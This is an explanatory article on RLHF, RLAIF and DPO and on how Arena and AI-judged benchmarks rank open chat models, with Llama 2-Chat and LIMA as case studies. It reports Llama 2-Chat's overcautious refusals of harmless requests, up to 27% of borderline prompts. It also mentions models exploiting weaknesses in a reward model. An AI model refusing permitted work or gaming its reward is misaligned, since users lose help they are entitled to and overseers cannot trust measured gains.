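# RLHF and RLAIF as Extra Training Stages, and What They Add to the Leaderboard Standing of Open Models

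## What the extra training stages do and how chat models are ranked

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model's judgements instead. Developers apply either method late in training, once the model can follow instructions. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Many chat models since then have had some training of this kind, including open models, whose weights anyone can download.

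Developers of open models often advertise them with a win rate or a rank on a public leaderboard. Both measure the finished model, so they do not separate the effect of the preference judgements from that of everything that came before. Separating the two requires some knowledge of both the training and the scoring.

### From pretraining to preferences

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Pretraining can teach a model facts, but nothing in it marks where an answer should stop. Lambert (2026) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base correctly names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, an executive order on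 faith-based organisations and a remark about the calendar of 2009.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called instruction tuning. Developers collect prompts and good answers to them, then train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. After SFT, the model treats the line about the president as a question and answers it.

The preference stage comes next. Suppose the SFT model writes two answers to the same prompt. One names Bush and gives his years in office, while the other names Bush and then digresses to his brother in Florida. An annotator picks the more focused answer. Training on many such pairs makes answers like the chosen ones more probable and answers like the rejected ones less so. Many developers now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as a correct final number or code that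 passes its tests.

Lambert gives the same prompt to Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on that Llama base with all of these methods. The model replies with two sentences, one naming Bush and one giving the dates of his two terms. Lambert credits SFT with the question-and-answer format and the preference stage mostly with style, plus a smaller gain in capability. The two outputs cannot confirm which stage contributed what, because they show only the results before and after all the extra training.

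How much the later stages can improve a model is debated. Lambert holds that pretraining sets most of a model's potential and that later training draws it out. The textbook's example is OLMoE Instruct, a small model from the same institute. Its second version kept most of the pretraining but changed the post-training, and its average score on a set of popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. This large gain is the result of the new post-training as a whole and can't be credited to any one method.

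### What a comparison adds to an example

During SFT, the loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the demonstrated answer. Every other continuation loses probability, whether it is nearly right or absurd, because the data contain no bad answers. Lambert describes preference training as working on whole responses, with negative feedback about the type of response to avoid. If a model tends to answer correctly and then ramble, a pair in which the rambling answer is rejected
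discourages the habit directly, whereas even thousands of concise demonstrations do so only indirectly.

This works best when the losing answer is one the model would have written itself. In the standard recipe, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the SFT model writes both answers, so the labels cover its own habits and mistakes. But collecting new pairs costs money, and developers often reuse public pairs written by other models. When the model that wrote the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the winning answers, which reduces the mismatch between the model and the data.

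It is also easier to compare responses than to write one. Someone who could not write a good sonnet can often pick the better of two. A demonstration has to be a single "correct" response, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that tone, politeness, harmlessness and creativity are hard to pin down in one.

A preference label doesn't record why the annotator preferred a reply, though. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. The question is who the South African president is, and one model's reply is just the name Jacob Zuma. The other model's reply names Cyril Ramaphosa, with a caution that the model's knowledge ends at its last update and advice to check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second reply, which is more accurate but also longer and more cautious,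 so training on that pair rewards any of those three qualities. Lambert lists length bias among the known side effects of RLHF, and notes that RLHF also takes more computing, data and time than SFT.

### Reward models, PPO and DPO

The older form of the preference stage begins with a reward model. Developers take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number: a score r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. To connect scores with choices they usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

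`P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )`

Here y_w is the winning answer, y_l the losing one, and σ the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The loss for one preference pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

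`L_R = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )`

Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. The loss is 0.69 when both answers score the same, 0.31 when the preferred answer scores 1 higher, and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes nothing, and a reward score means little by itself.

With the reward model fixed, developers train the language model to

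`maximise: average r(x, y) − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )`

π_θ is the model in training, with θ for its weights, and π_ref is a frozen reference copy, normally the SFT model. The average covers prompts and π_θ's own answers to them. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, and β scales the penalty for that difference. For a single answer the penalty is β · log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). With β at 0.1, an answer that has become about 150 times as probable as under the SFT model (a log ratio of 5) loses half a point of reward.

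The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from answers close to what the SFT model writes, and its scores become less reliable for answers further from those. Liu and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the language model may drift away from the SFT model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model without really improving. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty also keeps the model from narrowing its answers to a few high-scoring ones.

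The usual algorithm for this objective is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It samples new answers, scores them, makes the high-scoring ones more probable, and limits how far each update can move the model. The procedure needs a lot of compute because it runs several models at once and samples constantly, and Rafailov and colleagues describe it as often unstable.

Their alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), removes the separate reward model and the sampling. The derivation starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

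`π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)`

The best model, π*, takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. Computing Z(x) is impractical, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But solving the equation for the reward gives

`r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)`

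and the last term is the same for both answers to a prompt. It cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss that contains only the language model and its reference copy:

`L_DPO = −log σ( β·log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )`

This example uses the prompt about the president with invented numbers and a β of 0.1. The SFT model assigns the tidy answer a log-probability of −24 and the rambling answer −22, which makes the rambling answer about seven times as likely. The margin in the table is the quantity inside σ.

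| State of the model | Log-probability, winner | Log-probability, loser | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (same as SFT model) | −24 | −22 | 0 | 0.69 |
| After some training | −21 | −27 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| Another possible result | −26 | −32 | 0.8 | 0.37 |

At the start both ratios are 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. The SFT model's preference for the wrong answer doesn't affect this loss, because DPO measures only change from the reference model. In the second row, the winner's log ratio has risen to 3 and the loser's has fallen to −5, so the margin is 0.1 × (3 + 5) = 0.8. The implied probability that the tidy answer wins is σ(0.8), or 69%, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37.

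The third row has the same loss, but both responses have become less probable than they were under the SFT model, the loser more so. The loss doesn't prevent the winner's probability from falling.

The strength of each update depends on how wrong the model still is about the pair. The gradient weights the winner's and loser's terms by σ(−margin), which is 0.50 at the start of the example and 0.31 in the later rows. A pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin has little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

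In 2023 experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of texts better than PPO and matched or improved on existing methods in summarization and single-turn dialogue. Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, whereas PPO also uses scores for new answers that the model produces during training.

### When a language model supplies the label

RLAIF changes how the preference labels are produced. The developer gives a language model, acting as the judge, a prompt, two answers and written instructions on what to prefer, then stores the preferred answer as y_w and the other as y_l. The human contribution to the labels can shrink to those written instructions, as Rafailov and colleagues note of early work on harmlessness. The reward model, PPO and DPO then run as before.

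If an AI judge gives answer A an 80% probability of being better than answer B, the developer can train the reward model on the loss −[0.8·log σ(d) + 0.2·log σ(−d)], where d is A's score minus B's. An uncertain judgment then pushes the two scores apart less than a confident one. Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position, so developers commonly ask twice, with the order swapped.

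AI labels cost far less than human labels, but a single AI judge applies the same biases to every pair of answers. Human annotators disagree with one another, so some of their biases average out. If the AI judge favors long answers, the trained model learns to write long answers. If a similar judge later scores the model on a benchmark, part of any gain may come from matching that judge's biases.

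### Arena votes and the fitted rating

Arena is a public website where visitors compare chatbots. The research group LMSYS opened it in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it later became a company, first named LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that a visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The models' names then appear, and only votes cast before that count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes, and 77% of the conversations were in English. The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November lists 9.2 million votes and 427 models.

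Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula again, now applied to whole models instead of single answers. It gives each model one number for its strength, choosing the set of numbers that best predicts all the votes at once. The site first used Elo, the chess system, which updates ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. LMSYS's December 2023 *Chatbot Arena* update explained that the site switched because a chess player's strength changes over time, but a model with fixed weights stays the same, so the order of the games should not matter. A tie counted as half a win and half a loss.

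The ratings keep the chess scale, on which the gap between two models predicts how often the higher one wins:

`win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))`

| Gap in rating points | Expected win rate of the higher model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 30 | 54% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The gaps between the top models are small. On the November 2026 board, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1,527 points, seven more than the next model, so it should win 51 of every 100 votes between the two. It is 34 points ahead of the fifteenth-place model and should beat it about 55% of the time. When ratings are this close, a few points can move a model many places, so a change in rank is less informative than a change in rating. The ratings have no natural zero, and adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change any prediction, so comparisons are safest within a single edition of the board.

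### Error margins

Arena estimates each rating from a limited number of votes and publishes a 95% confidence interval with it. LLM Reference, a website that tracks Arena's data, listed Gemini 4 Argon at 1,517 ± 6.6 points on 22 October 2026, based on 10,083 votes. Six days later, it listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527.5 ± 9.4 points, based on 4,403 votes. Halving a margin of error takes roughly four times as many votes. If the errors in the two ratings were independent, the margin on the difference between them would be about 11 points, slightly more than the 10.5-point difference itself.

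Because the ratings are uncertain, Arena now gives every model a rank spread as well as a raw rank, which is its place in the order of ratings. The best rank in the spread is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval. The worst is 1 plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval.

An example published with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking code, fits ratings to a public set of votes released in July 2025. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model, ranks seventh, with an interval from 1,067.2 to 1,081.8. Only two models have intervals entirely above that range. The other seven in the top ten have intervals that overlap it, the last of them by a few hundredths of a point. The intervals are therefore consistent with any rank for DeepSeek-R1 from third to tenth, or lower.

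The intervals also depend on how Arena treats its votes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that since July 2025 the fit has given more weight to rare pairings, so that new or retired models count fairly, and that this widened the intervals. The company discards about 10% of votes as repeats of very common prompts, and under 4% more because the user tried to make a model reveal its identity.

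A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in which votes were collected, but not for who votes or which prompts they use. It also does not account for developers testing several versions in private and publishing only selected scores, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents.

### Style control

Voters respond to the look of an answer as well as its content. In August 2024 Arena's researchers began to estimate the two effects separately, with a method that Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They added measures of style to the regression that produces the ratings:

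`P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ · z )`

In this formula β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models (the letter has nothing to do with the β of DPO). The list z holds the differences in style between the two answers, and γ holds a coefficient for each difference, shared by all models. The original version has four measures: length in tokens, and the numbers of markdown headers, bold passages and lists. For length, the entry in z is

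`(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)`

The division makes the difference relative. A gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20. If long answers win more often across the whole site, the length coefficient accounts for that advantage, and the β of a model that tends to write long answers falls. Li and colleagues found that length had by far the largest effect, followed by formatting. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* described an extended version that also counts emojis and grades the emotional tone of each answer.

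Style control was the default for ordinary chat by August 2025 at the latest. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that on 26 August the company set its search leaderboard to plain Bradley-Terry because style worked differently there than in ordinary chat. LLM Reference still listed the style-controlled ranking as the default view in October 2026. Arena has also used the same method for other biases. In May 2026 it began to count votes from battles inserted into ordinary one-model chats. Users in these battles leaned towards the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat had an advantage, so Arena gave each bias its own coefficient.

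Li and colleagues acknowledge that this statistical correction has limits. A worked-out chain of reasoning makes an answer to a hard question both longer and better, and the regression cannot reliably separate the effects of length and quality on votes. The length coefficient may therefore include some of the effect of real quality. This matters especially for judging the preference stage, which typically makes answers longer and more heavily formatted, so a style-controlled rating removes part of what the stage added to the raw rating.

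### Benchmarks with an AI judge

Arena needs thousands of votes per model, which takes too long for a developer who wants a result the same day in the middle of a project. Three automatic benchmarks are faster. Each uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of voters.

MT-Bench, from 2023, consists of 80 two-turn conversations in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. GPT-4 grades each reply from 1 to 10 without comparing it to another model's, and the benchmark score is the average grade. Strong models soon scored near the top of the scale, only a few tenths of a point apart.

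AlpacaEval 2 has 805 single-turn instructions. GPT-4 Turbo judges the model's answers against reference answers that also come from GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the model's win rate, so 50% means parity with the reference. The length-controlled version, added in 2024, fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences with terms for the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length. It then sets the length term to zero to predict the win rate for answers of equal length. Arena's style control works similarly but uses one length coefficient for all models, while AlpacaEval estimates one for each. Raw and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores can differ by many points for the same model, so a published score is of little use unless the reader knows which kind it is.

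Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts from Arena conversations. In the first version, from April 2024, GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4, in both orders, and grades it on a five-step scale from a clear loss to a clear win. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the grades into a win rate against that older model. A second version in 2025 replaced the prompts, the comparison model and the judge, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

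The win rates on these benchmarks look like Arena win rates but measure only how often one particular judge prefers a model to one particular opponent. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a study of AI judges, found that their preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

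## Llama 2-Chat and the price of human feedback

OpenAI published the training method behind Llama 2-Chat in March 2022, eight months before it released ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT through SFT, reward modelling and PPO. A year later, Meta used the same steps, with far more human feedback, to build Llama 2-Chat as an open model.

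### InstructGPT

About 40 contractors did the human work for InstructGPT, which went into three datasets.

| Dataset | Training prompts | Human work per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | Write an answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | Rank 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | None |

A ranking of four answers contains six preference pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the reward model was trained on roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts. The PPO prompts needed no labels because the reward model scored the answers.

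OpenAI trained three sizes of InstructGPT, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. On prompts from customers who had not contributed training data, labellers preferred the smallest InstructGPT's answers to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This comparison measures the combined effect of SFT and PPO against a model not trained to follow instructions.

Comparison with SFT alone is a better measure of the preference stage. Ouyang and colleagues used their 175-billion-parameter SFT model as the baseline, and InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons against it, give or take 2 points. On Arena's scale that would be a gap of about 176 points. Labellers who had produced none of the training data ranked the models in much the same way, so the gain did not come only from fitting the tastes of the people who supplied the labels.

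Part of the gain may still come from the prompts. Labellers wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 SFT prompts, whereas customers supplied four fifths of the reward model's prompts and all of the PPO prompts. The test prompts also came from customers, so the preference stage trained the model on the kind of request used in the test. An SFT model trained on as many customer prompts might have closed some of the gap.

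SFT and PPO took far less computing than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues measure it in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of work at 10^15 operations per second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 of them, SFT took 4.9 and PPO took 60. PPO thus needed about twelve times as much computing as SFT, but less than 2% as much as pretraining.

PPO also weakened some abilities. On SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, GPT-3 scored 69.8 when the prompt included worked examples, the SFT model scored 65.9, and the model after plain PPO scored 52.0. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the PPO updates brought the score back to 69.9. Labellers liked the models trained with and without this text about equally, so the drop could not be detected from their preferences.

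### Fourteen batches of comparisons

Meta released Llama 2-Chat in July 2023 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Llama 2* that they began SFT with public instruction data but found that much of it lacked variety and quality. Results improved notably when they replaced millions of third-party examples with a smaller set from annotators at outside vendors, and they stopped collecting these after 27,540 examples.

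Meta stopped collecting written answers partly because the team compared 180 of the annotators' examples with the SFT model's own answers and found that the model's were often competitive. Paying people to write more answers seemed unlikely to help much, so Meta put more of the annotation effort into having annotators compare answers.

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt and saw two answers. To make the answers more varied, they came from two variants of the model with different randomness settings. The annotator had to choose one and rate it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better or unsure". Some annotators judged helpfulness, while others judged safety, with instructions to write prompts that might provoke a harmful answer.

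Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 and the last had 249,356, as more annotators joined and the existing ones became faster. The last three batches make up 45% of the total. Most comparisons came from conversations of several turns, with an average of 3.9 turns.

### Two reward models

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict. Touvron and colleagues give an example in each direction. An answer explaining how the organisers of a Ponzi scheme set it up scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help someone sell cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

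During PPO, Meta used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as risky or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. The Ponzi answer's safety score of 0.21 is above that threshold, so the answer would earn its high helpfulness score if the prompt had no tag.

Both reward models started from a chat model's weights, so that they would know what the chat model knew. A reward model with less knowledge might favour confident inventions that it could not recognise as false. Meta also changed the usual loss to make use of the annotators' grades:

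`L = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m )`

The margin m is larger when the annotator saw a clearer difference. In one version that Meta tested, m was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for the lowest grade. If the winner of a "significantly better" pair scores 1 point higher than the loser, the loss is 0.31 without the margin and 0.69 with it, so training with the margin pushes the two scores further apart. This version raised the helpfulness model's average accuracy only slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0%.

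The table shows how often each final reward model agreed with annotators on comparisons held back from training.

| Annotator's grade | Helpfulness model, helpfulness test | Safety model, safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Guessing would match the annotators' choice 50% of the time. When Meta tested GPT-4 without special training, it matched their choice on 58.6% of helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of safety pairs. The reward models did better but still failed to match the annotators' choice on more than a third of pairs. Many of those pairs were close calls on which people also disagree. InstructGPT's labellers, for example, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on the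 clear-cut pairs matters most for improving the chat model.

### From rejection sampling to PPO

After SFT, Meta trained five successive versions, called RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to V4, it used only rejection sampling. In this method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring answer as if a person had written it. For the final version, Meta applied PPO to a model that had already gone through rejection sampling.

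Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers for rejection sampling. The smaller models learned from its best answers, so their improvement came partly from imitating a larger model.

The repeated rounds caused some forgetting. Meta trained V3 only on answers from V2, and V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. For later versions, Meta added the best answers from all previous rounds, which it says fixed the problem.

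PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations. Each took about 330 seconds for the largest model, for a total of 18 to 37 hours. In *Llama 2*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert looked at Meta's chart of the successive versions and saw only a small extra gain from PPO. Most of the progress had come earlier, from rounds of new comparisons and rejection sampling.

### Why old comparisons lose their value

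Each round of training moves the chat model's answers further from those the reward model was trained on. Suppose the early comparisons mostly contrast rambling answers with concise ones. After two rounds, the chat model no longer rambles, and it gives two concise answers to a new prompt, one of which has a wrong date. The reward model learned little about such pairs from the old comparisons, so it may score the answers on something irrelevant, which further training would then reinforce.

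Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly in this way, so Meta collected comparisons of answers from the latest chat models before each new round of tuning. The previous model also answered some of the same prompts, so the team could compare the new and old models directly at no extra cost.

In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" data strictly means data from the most recent state of the model in training. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for answers from the current family of models. He recommends on-policy data in his textbook but concedes that the need for it "is not well documented". The support comes partly from the success of projects with several rounds, such as Llama 2 and early versions of Anthropic's Claude, but these projects also changed much else between rounds.

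Comparisons from earlier versions of a model, or from other models, can still be useful. Meta kept public preference data from other models in its training mix and saw no harm from it. OpenAI collected most of InstructGPT's comparisons on answers from SFT models and only some on answers from PPO models, and still got a large gain over SFT. But InstructGPT did not go through five rounds, and fresh data should matter more as a model moves further from its starting point.

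New comparisons also become less informative as the model improves. The share of pairs that annotators graded "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply over the 14 batches because both answers were good. The reward models did little better than chance on these pairs. Meta partly offset this by asking annotators for harder prompts over time. Even so, the reward models were still improving with more data when collection ended.

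### Win rates against ChatGPT

Touvron and colleagues chart Llama 2-Chat's win rate against ChatGPT from the first SFT models through RLHF-V5, using 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts. With Meta's own reward models scoring the responses, Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety only after RLHF-V3. Human raters compared the final 70-billion-parameter model with ChatGPT on a separate set of more than 4,000 prompts, with three raters for each.

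| Version of Llama 2-Chat | Judge | Result against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| After RLHF-V3 | Meta's reward models | Above 50% on both helpfulness and safety |
| Latest version | GPT-4 | Above 60% |
| Finished 70B model | People | 36% wins, 31.5% ties, 32.5% losses |
| Finished 70B model, ChatGPT without a system prompt | People | 44% wins |

The first row is the weakest evidence, because Meta had used the same kind of reward model to choose the answers for training. To check that these scores tracked human preferences, the team also scored the versions with a more general reward model trained on public data, and found no sign that the two sets of scores were diverging. Even so, Llama 2-Chat's lead was smaller when judged with GPT-4 than with Meta's reward models.

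People rated the two chatbots almost equally. If a tie counts as half a win, Llama 2-Chat's score is 51.8%, or about 12 points on Arena's scale. A 60% win rate would be about 70 points. The gap can't be attributed to the judge alone, because the prompts differed and GPT-4's set included many about safety. But a developer who published only GPT-4's verdict would have reported a clear win that the human ratings don't support.

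The human evaluation result also depended on the system prompt, a text placed before the conversation that asks for helpful, respectful and safe answers. In the main test, Meta gave ChatGPT the same system prompt as Llama 2-Chat. When ChatGPT had no system prompt, Llama 2-Chat's share of wins rose from 36% to 44% overall, and from 36% to nearly 49% on single-turn prompts. Both increases are larger than the 3.5-point difference between wins and losses in the main test.

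Style also influenced the annotators, who preferred Llama 2-Chat's phrasing on some factual questions that both models answered correctly. The test had no prompts about coding or reasoning, and Llama 2's base model was far behind the one underlying ChatGPT on coding benchmarks.

The lead over other open models was much larger. The 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, which Meta tested but did not release, won more than 75% of comparisons with Vicuna-33B, a chat model trained without a preference stage. Vicuna started from the older Llama 1, so the two models also differed in pretraining.

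These results leave it unclear how much of the gain came from the preference stage. The human tests compared finished models, so they do not show how far behind the SFT model was. The chart starts with SFT, but each later version also brought new prompts and other changes. After V3, for instance, Meta added a separate fine-tuning method that helps the model remember an instruction over many turns. InstructGPT's 73.4% measures the stage's effect more directly.

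Touvron and colleagues go further and claim that preference training can make a model write better than the people who train it. A model that imitates written answers also learns from the careless ones, and its best work is limited by the skill of the best annotators. Comparisons avoid that limit because judging is easier than writing. The 180-example check fits this argument but doesn't test it, because those answers came from the SFT model, which had not yet been trained on comparisons.

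The preference stage also made Llama 2-Chat refuse harmless requests, which none of these win rates measured. Within days of the release, users found that it would not explain how to make spicy mayonnaise or how to "kill" a computer process. In Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, Lambert reported that the model refused up to 27% of borderline prompts in Meta's own tests. A popular explanation was too much RLHF. In Lambert's version, a reward model with 65% to 75% accuracy will eventually mislead a chat model that trains against it for too long. Meanwhile, toxic answers almost disappeared, falling on the ToxiGen test from 24.6% for the pretrained 70-billion-parameter model to 0.01% for the chat model.

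### What human comparisons cost

The best-known prices for this work are Nathan Lambert's estimates. They rest on staff numbers and market rates for data, not on Meta's accounts.

| Item | Lambert's estimate | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One human comparison | $5 to $20 | Early 2025 |
| A small six-week data contract | About $500,000 | 2026 |
| Llama 2's comparisons | About $8 million | July 2023 |
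| All of Llama 2's post-training | $10 million to $20 million | Early 2025 |
| All of Llama 3.1's post-training | More than $50 million | Early 2025 |

The early-2025 figures come from Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025*, and the contract figure comes from Lambert's textbook. Lambert first estimated the cost of the comparisons at $20 million or more, but corrected it to $8 million because he had miscounted multi-turn conversations.

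The estimates are only roughly consistent. At $5 to $20 each, 1.4 million comparisons would cost $7 million to $28 million. The upper figure exceeds Lambert's estimate for all of Llama 2's post-training, so Meta probably paid near the bottom of the range. The $8 million estimate works out to about $5.60 per comparison.

Even at that price, the comparisons may have cost as much as the computing for pretraining. Meta used 3.3 million GPU hours to pretrain the Llama 2 models. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $6.6 million, excluding staff, experiments and failed runs. OpenAI's finding that preference training needs little computing therefore leaves out the cost of human feedback, which can exceed the cost of computing.

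For Llama 3.1, Interconnects assumes a similar amount of preference data to Llama 2. The total cost is higher because the models are larger and the post-training team had about 200 people. Lambert estimates that Tülu 3, an academic project that bought no human data, cost more than $1 million. An AI label costs less than a cent, but human labels are only one part of the total cost.

At the same prices, a small contract of $500,000 buys between 25,000 and 100,000 comparisons, while Meta's last weekly batch alone had almost 250,000.

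Lambert also describes obstacles other than money. Vendors have too few skilled annotators and favour large or famous customers, and buyers must reserve work on mathematics or coding weeks ahead. Once the contract starts, data arrives every week, and the buyer has to train on it quickly enough to correct the instructions for the next batch. Teams discard more of the early batches because of quality problems and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If it hasn't, the deliveries continue anyway, and annotators compare answers from a model the team no longer trusts. The need for fresh data makes this expensive, because the buyer can't store the comparisons until the training works.

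### Public preference data

Developers who cannot afford a contract can download comparisons that others have collected. These were the main public human datasets that Touvron and colleagues listed beside Meta's own in 2023:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Material |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 1,038,480 | Answers on question-and-answer sites |
| OpenAI Summarize | 176,625 | Summaries |
| Anthropic Helpful and Harmless | 166,353 | Conversations with a chatbot |
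| Stanford Human Preferences | 74,882 | Posts on the forum Reddit |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 13,333 | Answers based on web searches |

The largest of these sets compares answers written by people, not language models, and takes its preferences from the votes of website users. The Anthropic set is closest to what Meta needed, but Meta collected more than eight times as many comparisons for its own set, which it did not release.

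More recent public data comes mainly from the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference are, according to Lambert, the largest recent sets of human preferences released for models. As of 2026, according to the textbook, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. One reason is that vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data they buy.

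Downloaded comparisons also have the weakness that Meta paid to avoid, since their answers come from other models or from people rather than from the developer's own model. A developer can instead have a reward model label new answers from its own model, but that reward model was also trained on someone else's data. Lambert writes that many new teams skip human data altogether and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model.

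## LIMA and Vicuna, chat models with no preference stage

Developers who can't pay for human comparisons can also skip the preference stage. In May 2023, two months before the release of Llama 2-Chat, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) from Meta and three universities argued in *LIMA* that these developers would lose little by skipping it. They trained the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model with SFT on 1,000 examples, using no reward model or preference pairs.

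### A thousand examples

Most of the examples came from websites: 400 answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 wikiHow articles and 150 pieces of creative writing from a Reddit forum. The team wrote another 200 prompts and answers and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. It wanted the prompts to vary but the answers to share the style of a helpful assistant, so it dropped Stack Exchange answers that were too short, too long or in the first person.

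In the main test, crowd workers compared LIMA's answer with another model's answer to each of 300 prompts. They chose the better answer, or neither if neither answer was significantly better.

| Opponent | LIMA better or tied | Opponent better |
|---|---|---|
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, with RLHF) | 65% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% | 57% |

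The middle column counts ties as well as wins, which makes LIMA look stronger than it was. LIMA lost to Bard more often than it won, even though the column shows 58%. It did win more often than it lost against DaVinci003.

Zhou and colleagues explain the result with their superficial alignment hypothesis. They argue that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a few good examples should be enough, and more of the same kind should add little.

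Their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model fit this. Training on sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the answers, but filtering the examples for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. The large model also needed few example dialogues to hold a conversation. It failed in 15 of 42 turns with no multi-turn examples, and in 1 of 46 after the team added 30 dialogues.

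The result against DaVinci003 doesn't isolate the effect of the preference stage, though, because the two models also differed in pretraining and SFT data. The team never gave LIMA a preference stage to see what it would add. The only opponent with the same base model as LIMA was a version of Alpaca that the team trained with SFT on 52,000 examples. Neither model had a preference stage, so LIMA's win is evidence for choosing examples carefully but not evidence against RLHF.

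The test also had only 300 prompts, so sampling error alone is 5 or 6 points either way on each percentage. The paper doesn't give the number of crowd workers. The team members who wrote 230 of the prompts had been in close contact with the colleagues who wrote training prompts. Of 50 test prompts the team checked, 43 had a training example in a related format.

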